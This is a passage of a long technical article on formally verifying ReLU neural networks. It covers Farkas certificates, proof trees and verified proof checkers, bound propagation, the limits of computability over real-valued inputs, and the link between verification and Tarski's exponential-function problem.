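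The complete verifier described in the first section goes through the possible patterns in which each unit either passes its total on or outputs zero. N units have at most 2^N such patterns. Under each pattern, a unit with total s and output z obeys linear constraints, which are s ≥ 0 and z = s if it passes its total on, or s ≤ 0 and z = 0 if it outputs zero. The verifier adds the limits on the inputs, the equations that define the network and the negation of the specification, then uses linear programming to solve or refute the resulting system. The input values in any solution are a counterexample. If no system has a solution, the refutations together prove that there is no counterexample. Either result satisfies the BHK clause for "or".

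*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) proves that verification is decidable for a much larger class of specifications. These include fairness (changing only an applicant's gender never changes a loan decision) and the equivalence of two networks, which would let an engineer replace a large network with a small one. The method writes numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and builds an automaton, a simple machine that reads such strings and accepts exactly those that satisfy the specification. A program can then check whether the automaton accepts any string. The proof relies on the graph of ReLU consisting of two straight pieces, and nobody knows whether the result extends to networks that also use certain smooth activation functions.

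### Farkas' lemma

A solution to a system of inequalities is easy to check. Farkas' lemma, named after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas, provides something equally easy to check when there is no solution. Write the system as Av ≤ b, where v is the list of unknowns, each row of A holds the coefficients of one inequality, and b holds the right-hand sides. Then exactly one of the following is true:

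- Some v satisfies Av ≤ b.
- Some list of multipliers y, none of them negative, satisfies yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

The second condition means that if you multiply each inequality by its multiplier and add the results, the unknowns cancel and leave "0 ≤ a negative number". No v can make that true, so the system has no solution. This proves one half of the lemma. The harder half is that multipliers exist whenever the system has no solution. Its proof is also constructive, because the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, can build the multipliers as it runs.

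If A and b contain only fractions, the multipliers can be fractions too, so a checker can use exact arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) also proves that a system with d unknowns needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however many inequalities it contains.

### An example with both answers

An example is the claim that the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) stays below 1.1 for x from 0 to 2. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1.

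Let p and q be the outputs of the first and second units. A counterexample would have p − q ≥ 1.1. Since x is never negative here, the first unit always outputs its total, so p = x. The second unit switches at x = 1, which gives two cases. The table lists the inequalities used to refute each case, all with multiplier 1. Every other inequality has multiplier 0.

| Source of the inequality | Case x ≤ 1, where q = 0 | Case x ≥ 1, where q = x − 1 |
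|---|---|---|
| The supposed violation | −p + q ≤ −1.1 | −p + q ≤ −1.1 |
| The first unit | p − x ≤ 0 | p − x ≤ 0 |
| The second unit | −q ≤ 0 | x − q ≤ 1 |
| The case itself | x ≤ 1 | (multiplier 0) |
| Sum | 0 ≤ −0.1 | 0 ≤ −0.1 |

Seven multipliers therefore cover infinitely many inputs. For any fraction from 0 to 2, comparing it with 1 identifies the right column, and the sum in that column turns a supposed violation into a contradiction. This procedure is the construction that the BHK clause for "for all" requires.

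If the claim is instead "f(x) is at most 0.9", a counterexample must have p − q > 0.9. The first case has a solution, x = 1 with p = 1 and q = 0, so the program returns the witness x = 1, where the network's output is 1.

The claim "f(x) is at most 1" is true, but no smaller bound holds. Its violation would be the strict inequality p − q > 1, and the sum in each case is 0 < 0, which is also a contradiction. A checker can therefore accept a total of exactly zero when a strict inequality has a positive multiplier.

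### Why absence is harder to prove

Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, but proving that none exists requires a certificate. With the method above, that certificate may need one list of multipliers for each of 2^N cases.

Complexity theory suggests that any method will need long certificates for some networks. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, where "short" and "quickly" mean within some fixed power of the size of the input. Bollig shows that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in NP. Deciding whether it has none is therefore coNP-complete. If every network without a counterexample had a short, quickly checkable proof of that fact, NP and coNP would be the same class, but most computer scientists expect that they differ.

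The first published proof of NP-completeness had gaps in showing both that the problem is in NP and that it is NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The original argument for membership in NP was that one can guess a counterexample and run the network on it. But inputs are arbitrary numbers, so the proof must also establish that if counterexamples exist, at least one is short enough to write down. The method in the conference version of the repair, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), is to guess whether each ReLU unit is active or inactive and then find the input by linear programming.

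One can show that the problem is hard by turning logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1, for false or true. Then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise, so it computes "a or b or c". For "not a", use 1 − a. A network can add up the results for a list of such clauses, and the sum equals the number of clauses only when all are true. To exclude inputs such as 0.4, the network also outputs ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a) − 0.5 for each variable, which is zero only when a is 0 or 1. A verifier that can tell whether any input produces these target outputs can therefore decide whether the puzzle has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

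Sälzer and Lange found that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this to any output threshold and any region that isn't completely flat. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete for deep networks only four units wide. If the units have no ReLU, the problem is a single linear program and can be solved in polynomial time.

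These results are about the worst case. In a small region many units may never change sides, and a verifier that can prove this doesn't have to split on them.

### Proof trees

Practical verifiers split the problem into cases only as needed, instead of listing all 2^N in advance. Marabou, a widely used verifier, first ignores the ReLU constraints and solves the linear part of the problem. If the linear part has no solution, there is no counterexample. If Marabou finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise Marabou picks one unit, splits the problem into that unit's two cases, and repeats this for each.

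A proof tree records the splits. Each branching point identifies a split, and each leaf holds the multipliers that refute the case reached there. Marabou stores the network as equations and upper and lower bounds on every variable, so a leaf needs only one multiplier per equation. The checker adds up the multiplied equations and uses the bounds to confirm that the left side of the sum is always negative, although the equations require it to be zero.

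*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1. Two units compute f₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output is y = 2f₂ − f₁. The query is whether y can lie between 4 and 5. Marabou splits on the second unit. In the case where f₂ = 0, the proof uses the equation 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0 with multiplier 1. Since f₁ is at least 0 and the query requires y to be at least 4, the left side is at most −4. In the other case, f₂ is at most 1, so the left side is at most −2. The equation therefore cannot hold in either case, and y cannot lie between 4 and 5.

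f₂ is at most 1 in both cases, so the second calculation would have been enough without a split. Solvers often leave such unnecessary steps in their proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the necessary part can also be very large, because the number of splits may grow exponentially with the number of units.

### The Imandra checker

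Marabou is a large program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so a bug or a rounding error could make it miss a counterexample. Desmartin and colleagues consider it close to infeasible to prove a mature verifier correct, so they proved a checker correct instead. They wrote the checker in Imandra, a theorem prover that uses a subset of OCaml and exact arithmetic. The theorem applies directly to the code that runs, without an extraction step.

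The checker starts at the root of the tree. At each split on a unit, it checks that the unit belongs to the original query and computes the new bounds for both branches itself. At each leaf, it builds the weighted sum from the stored multipliers and checks that the unknowns cancel and the remaining constant is negative.

The soundness theorem is that if the checker returns "true" for a query and a proof tree, no assignment of values satisfies the query. The proof is by induction on the tree. For a leaf, it uses Farkas' lemma. For a split, it shows that any solution at the branching point also satisfies one of the two branches, so refuting both is enough. The proof needs only the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, that suitable multipliers rule out a solution. The converse, that such multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, matters for finding them, which is Marabou's job. If Marabou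 supplies bad multipliers, the checker rejects the proof. The group's earlier preprint, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), certified the use of Farkas' lemma but proved only some of the facts about splits.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of queries without counterexamples, one about a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide and the other about a robot controller. The times are averages per query.

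| | Vehicle collisions | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou solves the query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Marabou's own C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The Imandra checker took four to five times as long as Marabou had taken to solve the query, although checking a proof is usually much quicker than searching for one. On the collision network, the Imandra checker was thousands of times slower than the C++ checker. The developers attribute the gap to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists, which they could replace with faster data structures.

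The test was also limited to proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, and it ran Marabou with some optimizations switched off because the Imandra checker can't yet check the proofs they generate.

### Making the proofs smaller

Those optimizations deduce tighter bounds so that Marabou has fewer splits to make. For example, if z = ReLU(s) and z is at most 5, then s is also at most 5, even if its previous bound was 7. Each such deduction is a lemma that needs its own entry in the proof. Marabou stores every lemma as soon as it deduces it, even if no leaf turns out to depend on it.

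*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes unused lemmas from a proof. It starts from the contradiction at a leaf, finds the lemmas that supplied its bounds, then the lemmas behind those, and discards the rest. A second step looks for lemmas that a leaf uses but could do without. Suppose the weighted sum at a leaf is at most −2, and one lemma contributed to this by lowering a bound from 1 to 0. Without the lemma, the sum is at most −1, which is still negative, so the contradiction still holds and the lemma can be removed.

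On six benchmarks, their best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but it added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. On ACAS Xu, a benchmark of 45 collision-avoidance networks for drones with 300 ReLU units each, the average proof shrank from about 302,000 lists of multipliers to about 53,000.

Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more queries. The original version ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and settled the other 123. With only the first step added, it settled 151 and never ran out of memory. The remaining 29 reached the five-hour time limit.

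The same analysis can guide the search. When Marabou refutes a branch, the proof shows which of the splits leading to that branch the refutation depends on. *PICID* (2025) turns these splits into a rule that excludes every other branch containing the same combination, and stores a minimized proof with each rule.

Despite these gains in size, the proofs still depend on the C++ checker. Isac and colleagues list support for lemmas in the verified checker as future work.

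### Bound propagation

Another family of verifiers uses bound propagation, which calculates limits on each layer's outputs from limits on its inputs. The simplest form uses intervals. For x from 0 to 2, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 1, so f(x) is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that f(x) is below 1.1 or provide a counterexample (none exists). The bound is loose because it combines the largest value of the first unit with the smallest value of the second, and no single x produces both.

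Linear bounds retain the dependence on x. The output of a ReLU unit is never less than its total, so ReLU(x − 1) ≥ x − 1, and f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves the claim without splitting. More generally, ReLU(x − 1) ≥ α(x − 1) for any slope α from 0 to 1. The resulting upper bound on f is 2 − α, so a larger slope gives a tighter bound here. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier of this kind, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

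Sometimes no slope α gives a bound tight enough to prove a true claim. Let g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) for x from 0 to 3. This function rises to 1 at x = 1, falls to 0 at x = 2 and stays there, so it is always below 1.1. To bound g from above, the verifier replaces the second unit with the lower bound α(x − 1) and the third with the upper bound x/3, which is the lowest straight line that stays above ReLU(x − 2) on this region. The bound on g is then x − 2α(x − 1) + x/3. At x = 1 this equals 4/3 for every α, so the verifier cannot prove that g stays below 1.1. The point x = 1 is not a counterexample either, because g(1) = 1.

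α,β-CROWN then splits the region and tries again on the parts. For x from 0 to 2 the third unit always outputs zero, and α = 1/2 gives a bound of exactly 1. For x from 2 to 3 every unit passes its total on, and g is 0. The calculations are simple enough to run in parallel, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of subregions at once.

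Splitting the region doesn't always lead to an answer. Suppose the claim is that f(x) is at most 1, and the verifier uses only intervals. On a piece of [1, 2] with width w, the upper bound is 1 + w, so the verifier could keep splitting forever without proving the claim, even though it is true. Splitting on units, which α,β-CROWN can also do, must end because there are finitely many units.

A verifier that uses bound propagation alone therefore returns either a proof or "unknown". In BHK terms, "unknown" is not evidence for either side of "the network has a counterexample or it has none".

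### Certificates for bounds

A linear bound is also a weighted sum of inequalities, so it can have its own certificate. As Gokavarapu explains, one can prove that Av ≤ b implies cᵀv ≤ t by supplying nonnegative multipliers y with yᵀA = cᵀ and yᵀb ≤ t. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare fractions exactly.

His main example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two units, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3/4) and z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 3/4). The claim is that z₁ + z₂ is at most 1/2. The best straight-line upper bounds are z₁ ≤ x₁/4 and z₂ ≤ x₂/4. The proof adds these two bounds, each with multiplier 1, to x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, each with multiplier 1/4. The inputs cancel, which leaves z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1/2 without checking the four combinations of active and inactive units.

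The paper's example continues with a mistake that its own checker would catch. To refute the stronger violation z₁ + z₂ ≥ 7/12, the paper gives multiplier 0 to each of the two input limits and 1 to the other three inequalities. The sum still contains −x₁/4 and −x₂/4, so the certificate is invalid. With multiplier 1/4 on each input limit, as before, the unknowns cancel and the sum is 0 ≤ −1/12.

A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), proposes a verifier built around such certificates. It would use linear bounds where they are enough and exact cases only elsewhere, then combine the results into one tree-shaped certificate for the whole region. The paper proves the design sound and outlines how to test it on standard benchmarks. Marabou was already producing Farkas certificates and proof trees in 2022, so the certificates for linear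 bounds are probably the more useful part of the two proposals. Isac and colleagues want to add these to their own proofs and expect this to be harder than their work so far.

*TorchLean* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Lean. Solvers like α,β-CROWN run outside Lean and export their bounds and certificates. A small checker then compares these with a formal definition of the network. The project is still working to reproduce α,β-CROWN's full search inside Lean.

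### How large can the network be?

As of 2026, certificate-producing verification works on most queries about networks with a few hundred ReLU units, and on some about networks with nearly two thousand. The largest network tested by Isac and colleagues recognizes handwritten digits and has seven layers of 250 units (1,750 in all) and roughly 570,000 weights. The researchers split each robustness question into nine queries, one for each wrong digit, for a total of 189. With a limit of five hours per query, the original version of Marabou proved 107, and the best minimizing version proved 122 and timed out on the other 67.

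That network is probably close to Marabou's current limit, since the tests included every competition benchmark on which its proof-producing version scales reasonably well. Before minimization, the network's proofs contained an average of about 49,000 lists of multipliers. That is far fewer than the 2^1750 possible combinations of cases, but checking a proof still took 27 minutes on average, which minimization cut to between four and five. The largest network in the published tests of the verified Imandra checker is the collision predictor, with 137 units.

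## What changes when a network's inputs are real numbers?

The verifiers in the previous section rely on exact arithmetic with fractions, and a program can always tell whether one fraction is smaller than, equal to or larger than another. It cannot always do this with real numbers, because it cannot read every digit of √2 or of a measured voltage and has to work from approximations.

A real number is computable if some program takes any whole number n and returns a fraction less than 2^-n away from the real number. For √2 and n = 3, the program might return 11/8, which misses √2 by about 0.04, less than the allowed 0.125. Most real numbers have no such program, as Gayral and Hoyrup (2026) note in *Computable Ergodic Optimisation*. A program can still take one of these numbers as input, because it needs only the approximations, and those can come from a measuring instrument instead of another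 program.

No program can decide, for every computable real number, whether it is zero. For any program P, let x be 2^-k if P halts at step k, and 0 if P never halts. A program can approximate x within 2^-n by running P for n steps, then returning 2^-k if P halted at step k, or 0 if P is still running. Returning 0 is accurate enough because x is smaller than 2^-n if P halts later. Since x is zero exactly when P never halts, a test for zero would solve the halting problem. Whether x is nonzero is semi-decidable, because a program can request better approximations until one is further from zero than its own possible error.

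The case split in the first section raises the same problem. To show that every input within 0.4 of 1 gets label A, that proof compared x with 1, and no program can always do this when x is real. But the proof doesn't need the comparison. Suppose the score at x were below 0.1. Then the second calculation shows that x is not greater than 1, so x is at most 1. The first calculation rules that out too, so the score must be at least 0.1. The same reasoning lets a tree of Farkas certificates cover real inputs as well as fractions.

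### Why a classifier must leave some inputs unanswered

Suppose a program computes a function f of a real number. To return f(x) to within 2^-n, it reads only finitely many approximations of x before it stops. Those approximations are also valid for every number close enough to x, so the program would return the same result for all of them. A small enough change in x therefore changes f(x) by less than 2 × 2^-n. This holds for every n, so f is continuous.

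This restriction limits classifiers in particular, because a label can't change slightly. If a program gives x the label A after finitely many approximations, it also gives A to every input sufficiently near x. The inputs labelled A therefore form an open set, as do the inputs labelled B. A connected space, such as an interval or a box, can't be divided into two nonempty open sets that don't overlap, so a classifier that uses both labels on such a space must leave at least one input unlabelled.

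A program can still compute a neural network's scores when the inputs are real numbers, because the usual activation functions are continuous. The difficulty is in comparing the scores. Bollig defines the chosen label as the lowest-numbered one among those with the best score, and the small classifier in the first section gives label B when its score is exactly zero. A program can follow either rule for fractions, but not for real numbers in general, because both rules require it to decide whether two numbers are exactly equal.

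In *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, Crook, Morgan and colleagues define a classifier as a continuous procedure that takes an input and either returns a label or gives no answer, which can mean running forever. To treat a neural network as such a classifier, they set a threshold of at least 0.5 and assign a label only if that label's normalized score exceeds the threshold.

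### A classifier with its boundary at 1/3

Suppose the correct label for a real number x is A if x is above 1/3 and B if it is below. The program requests a fraction q within 2^-n of x, starting with n = 1. If q − 2^-n is more than 1/3, so is x, and the program returns A. If q + 2^-n is less than 1/3, it returns B. Otherwise it raises n by one and tries again.

At x = 0.34 the distance to the boundary is 1/150. The lowest approximation within 2^-9 of x is about 0.33805, and subtracting another 2^-9 leaves 0.33609, which is still above 1/3. So the program always settles the label by n = 9. It may finish sooner if an earlier approximation is high enough.

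At x = 1/3 the program never finishes. Every approximation q lies within 2^-n of 1/3, so neither test can succeed. This is true even though 1/3 is a fraction, and even if every request returns exactly 1/3. An answer of 1/3 to the request for n = 20 is also a valid approximation of a number slightly below 1/3, whose label is B, and of a number slightly above, whose label is A. A cleverer program would have the same problem, because it too would have to output a label after finitely many requests.

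Two searches run side by side to check whether the classifier is robust at the point 0.5. One looks for an accuracy sufficient to establish label A for the whole region at once, and the other tries fractions in the region until it finds one with label B.

- At radius 0.1 the region runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Every input is at least 1/15 from the boundary, so approximations within 2^-5 settle all of them, and the first search confirms robustness.
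- At radius 0.2 the region runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The second search eventually tries a fraction such as 0.31, which gets label B and is a counterexample.
- At radius exactly 1/6 the region starts at 1/3. No accuracy settles the inputs closest to that end, and no input gets label B, so neither search stops.

Crook and colleagues define a three-valued robustness test. It returns "yes" if every input up to and including distance r gets the same label, "no" if some input closer than r gets a different label, and nothing otherwise. They prove that a single program can carry out this test for any classifier on ordinary n-dimensional space, given only the ability to run the classifier.

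The test may need finer approximations near the critical radius. At 0.166 it still confirms robustness, but it may need approximations within 2^-12. An engineer can avoid the awkward case by approximating the critical radius instead of testing a single radius. If the test confirms robustness at 0.16 and refutes it at 0.17, the critical radius lies between them, and further tests can narrow that range to any desired width. Crook and colleagues prove that the critical radius is computable in this sense, provided the classifier doesn't leave a thick band of inputs unanswered. If it gave no answer for inputs from 0.3 to 0.35, for example, the test would give no answer for any radius from 0.15 to 0.2 and could not narrow the range further.

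The verifiers in the previous section never hang like this, because they receive more information. Given the radius as the fraction 1/6 and the classifier as the formula x − 1/3, they find the tie immediately by exact arithmetic. The three-valued test receives only approximations to the radius and a procedure for running the classifier. Because it needs no more than this, it works for every kind of classifier and for regions that come from imprecise measurements.

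### Compact and overt regions

A region of real-number inputs can contain infinitely many points, so a program cannot check them one by one in finite time. Crook and colleagues study four questions about such a region. If none of the answers listed for a question applies, a program trying to answer it runs forever.

| Question | "Yes" means | "No" means | The region must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some input get label A? | at least one does | never returned | overt |
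| Does every input get label A? | all of them do | never returned | compact |
| Is A the only label here? | every input gets A | some input gets another label | both |
| Do all inputs get the same label? | they all do | two inputs get different labels | both |

A region is computably compact if a program can confirm that a finite list of open balls covers the region, whenever it does. (On a line, an open ball is an interval without its endpoints.) This lets a program prove that a classifier returns A for every input in the region, whenever that is true. As explained above, each input labelled A has a small ball around it in which the classifier also returns A. If every input gets A, these balls cover the region, and by compactness finitely many of them are enough. The program goes through finite collections of such balls until it finds one that covers the region.

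The interval from 0.4 to 0.6, endpoints included, is compact. The method fails on the interval from 1/3 to 0.6 without the endpoint 1/3, which is not compact, even though every input there gets label A. The radii of the balls shrink to zero as the inputs approach 1/3, so no finite collection of balls covers the interval and the search never ends.

The corresponding property for "there exists" is overtness. A region is computably overt if a program can confirm that an open ball contains a point of the region, whenever it does. For closed regions in ordinary space, Gayral and Hoyrup give a more concrete equivalent: some program lists points of the region that come arbitrarily close to every point in it. For a closed interval with fractional endpoints, the program can list the fractions in the interval. If any input gets label B, so do all the inputs near it, and at least one of them will be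 on the list. A program can therefore try the listed points in turn and return the first that gets B, which is the witness that the BHK clause requires.

People rarely notice overtness because the regions they draw nearly always have it. One exception is the region that, for a program P, contains 0 and also contains 1 if P never halts. One method confirms covers for every P by waiting until the balls cover 0 and either they cover 1 or P has halted. But confirming that a small ball around 1 contains a point of the region requires confirming that P never halts, and no method does that for every P. If the classifier labels 1 as B but not 0, there is no general way to find out whether the region contains an input labelled B.

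Boxes with computable sides are both compact and overt, as are finite sets of computable points. We can therefore compute the lowest score that a network gives anywhere in such a box. Compactness provides lower bounds on that score, as a verifier does by bound propagation, and overtness provides upper bounds, as running the network on a sample input does. Gayral and Hoyrup prove, for the equivalent case of a maximum, that the two sequences of bounds converge to the exact value when the set has both properties.

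Crook and colleagues show which questions a general method can answer. They don't intend anyone to run their procedures, and they make no claim about how long the searches would take. Approximations cannot always determine whether a network meets a specification on an open region or at a distance of exactly r.

### Smooth activation functions

For a ReLU network with fractional weights, exact arithmetic can settle ties that approximations cannot, but for many other networks nobody knows whether any method can. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x) = (e^x − e^-x)/(e^x + e^-x), is a smooth activation function that rises from −1 to 1. The sigmoid, σ(x) = e^x/(e^x + 1), has a similar shape but rises from 0 to 1. Suppose a specification requires a tanh network's score to be positive for every input in a box. If the lowest score is above or below zero, good enough approximations will show which. If it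 is exactly zero, no approximation can establish that, and a verifier would have to prove an exact equation involving exponentials.

In 1951, the logician Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides whether any statement about the real numbers is true, provided the statement uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives, "for all" and "there exists". He then asked whether such an algorithm still exists when statements may also contain the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that this question is equivalent to whether verification is decidable for networks with a certain set of activation functions.

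One direction is fairly simple. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify networks, since one can replace each y = tanh(x) by the equation (e^x + e^-x) × y = e^x − e^-x. For the other direction, the proof has to rebuild multiplication and exponentials out of activation functions. It uses sigmoid, tanh and a third function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. For any x between 0 and 1,

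ln(x) = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 × tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x),

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. At x = 1/2 the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which add up to −0.6931, the logarithm of 1/2. For x of at least 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln(x). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a query can now express c = a × b for positive numbers as ln(c) = ln(a) + ln(b). With multiplication and logarithms available, it can express a restricted form of the exponential function too, and a theorem by the logicians Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie shows that deciding statements about that form is enough to answer Tarski's question.

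The paper's abstract mentions sigmoid and tanh but not NLReLU, which few networks use. Isac and colleagues say that the second direction of their proof currently depends on NLReLU. For networks with only tanh units, the proof shows that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable, but it doesn't show the converse. So exact verification of these networks could be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not. Sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer already have a decision procedure.

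Tarski's problem still seems to be open in late 2026. In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) described the decidability of the real numbers with exponentiation as a conjecture. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that a decision algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Take n real numbers for which no sum of rational multiples is zero unless every coefficient is zero. Schanuel's conjecture for real numbers is that these numbers and their exponentials always include n that together satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients. For the single number 1, this means that e satisfies no such equation, which has been proved. The general case would rule out every unexpected coincidence between exponentials. Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that the algorithm exists if and only if a weaker form of the conjecture is true.

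*On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof that makes the algorithm easy to describe. The proof starts from a short list of axioms, chiefly that the exponential function is its own derivative and that every bounded set definable in the language has a least upper bound. If Schanuel's conjecture holds, these axioms prove or refute every statement in Tarski's language. The algorithm therefore lists all proofs from the axioms until it reaches a proof of the statement or of its negation. Anyone could write this program today. Because the axioms are true of the real numbers, any answer it gives is correct whether or not the conjecture holds. Only the guarantee that it always stops depends on the conjecture. This is a practical case of Kreisel's worry from the first section, a construction without a proof that it works. Listing proofs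 is also too slow to be a practical way to verify a network.

### Allowing a small tolerance

Most engineers don't need to know whether a lowest score is exactly zero. If they accept two answers that overlap slightly, the undecidable case disappears. Choose a small positive fraction δ, and accept either of these:

- Every input in the region has a positive score.
- Some input in the region has a score of at most δ.

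A program can choose between the two answers by computing a fraction q within δ/2 of the lowest score in the region, which is possible for any computable network on a box. If q is greater than δ/2, the lowest score is positive and the first answer is true. Otherwise, the lowest score is at most δ and the second is true. The program always finishes because it only has to compare two fractions, q and δ/2.

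For the classifier with its boundary at 1/3, let the score be x − 1/3 and let δ be 0.01. Within radius 0.1 of the point 0.5, the lowest score is about 0.067, so the program gives the first answer. At radius 1/6, the lowest score is 0, so the program gives the second. At radius 0.16, the lowest score is about 0.0067 and both answers are true. The program's answer then depends on the approximations it receives, and could differ on a second run.

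In BHK terms, this is a proof of an "or" statement that indicates which side holds. However, the second answer no longer guarantees a counterexample, because the input it refers to may have a small positive score and the right label. This is often acceptable, since a network that passes by less than δ has little margin for error.

Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proved a much more general result in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012). It covers statements built from any computable functions, including exponentials, tanh and sine, provided that each "for all" and "there exists" ranges over a bounded interval. Given such a statement and a positive δ, their algorithm reports either that the statement is true or that a version strengthened by δ is false. By contrast, no algorithm can exactly decide every statement in Tarski's language once sine, exponentials and the constants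 π and ln 2 are added.

Allowing a tolerance also limits how hard the problem can be. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that computing a network's highest output within an error ε is NP-complete for ReLU, sigmoid and other activation functions whose slope is bounded. They show how to turn any specification made of linear inequalities into a question about a single output. If y and z must both be at least zero, a few extra units compute −ReLU(−y) − ReLU(−z), which is at least zero only when both are. To express that y is negative, they add an input e that must be positive and compute −e − y. These additions increase the network's size only in proportion to the length of the specification.

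In their decision version of the problem, the verifier must decide whether the highest output is at least −ε, instead of at least 0. Read literally, this only moves the threshold, and an output of exactly −ε is as hard to recognize as one of exactly 0. The tolerance helps only if the verifier may give either answer when the highest output is between −ε and 0.

### Searching the real numbers in Agda

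In *Exact Real Search*, Ambridge (2023) turned the idea behind compactness into programs and proved much of the theory in Agda. His central notion is the searchable type, which has a function that takes any decidable property and returns a member with that property if one exists. If the returned member lacks the property, then every member does, so testing that one member decides whether any member has it.

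Finite types are searchable by trying each member. The natural numbers are searchable only if we assume the limited principle of omniscience, which says that every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s either contains a 1 or consists entirely of 0s. This principle is a special case of excluded middle. The type of all such sequences is far larger than the natural numbers, but the computer scientist Martín Escardó showed that it can be searched. A procedure that decides a property of sequences must answer after reading finitely many digits, so only finitely many beginnings matter. In Escardó's original setting every definable function is continuous, but Agda's logic doesn't guarantee this. Ambridge therefore requires each property to come with a proof of uniform continuity, which includes a number d such that the first d digits always determine the answer.

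He represents a real number from −1 to 1 as an infinite sequence of the digits −1, 0 and 1, in which the nth digit is worth 1/2^n. For example, the digits 1, −1, 1 followed by zeros stand for 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/8, or 3/8. He deliberately uses a system in which most numbers have several representations. With ordinary binary digits, a program computing a number near 1/2 would have to decide whether the number's first digit is 0 or 1, which is the same boundary problem as at 1/3.

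Ambridge proved in Agda that negation, averaging and multiplication of these sequences are correct and uniformly continuous. He also used Agda to prove general theorems about search, optimization (finding an input that makes a function as small as possible) and regression (finding parameters that fit a model to data). Because the proofs are constructive, he could compile them to Haskell and run them on a laptop.

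The programs ran slowly. A search for a number whose square agrees with 1/2 in its first six digits took 24 seconds and returned 0.703125, whose square is about 0.494. Asking for seven digits exhausted the program's memory for function calls. Finding the minimum of x² took 1.5 seconds at two digits of precision and 81 seconds at three. Regression did better. Given three observations of a simple function, the program took 37 seconds at 16 digits of precision to recover a parameter of −1/3 as −0.33334.

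The searches are slow because they try up to 2^d candidates, and multiplication needs many more digits of input than it produces. None of the examples is a neural network.

Ambridge and a colleague, Andrew Sneap, also wrote a Java version that uses a different representation, adapted from the one in Android's calculator app. This version found a square root of 1/2 at precision 25 in 32 seconds. With branch and bound, which discards any interval that cannot contain the minimum, it finished problems on which exhaustive search had hung. But nobody has verified the Java code, and one of its printed results looks wrong. For the polynomial x⁶ + x⁵ − x⁴ + x² between −2 and 2, the thesis reports a minimum of about −0.0437 near x = −0.9005. The polynomial is about 0.094 at that point and about −0.136 at x = −1.2. The formula may be a misprint, but without a proof that the program is correct, a reader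 can't rule out a bug.

The optimization theorem in the Agda version refers to an ordering that Ambridge defined on digit sequences, and he has not yet proved that this ordering matches the usual order of the real numbers. He lists that proof as further work, along with a formal proof that branch and bound converges.

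## Does a proof that a good network exists tell us how to train one?

The universal approximation theorem is the best-known result about what neural networks can do. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) states it for networks whose activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. For every continuous function on a box and every tolerance, some such network approximates the function to within that tolerance throughout the box.

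What a proof of this theorem provides depends on the proof. George Cybenko's 1989 proof for sigmoid-like activation functions is classical. It supposes that networks cannot approximate some continuous function and derives a contradiction, so it produces no weights. For ReLU networks with one input, a constructive proof is easy, because a network can join points on a graph with straight lines. To approximate x² from 0 to 1 with five lines, use

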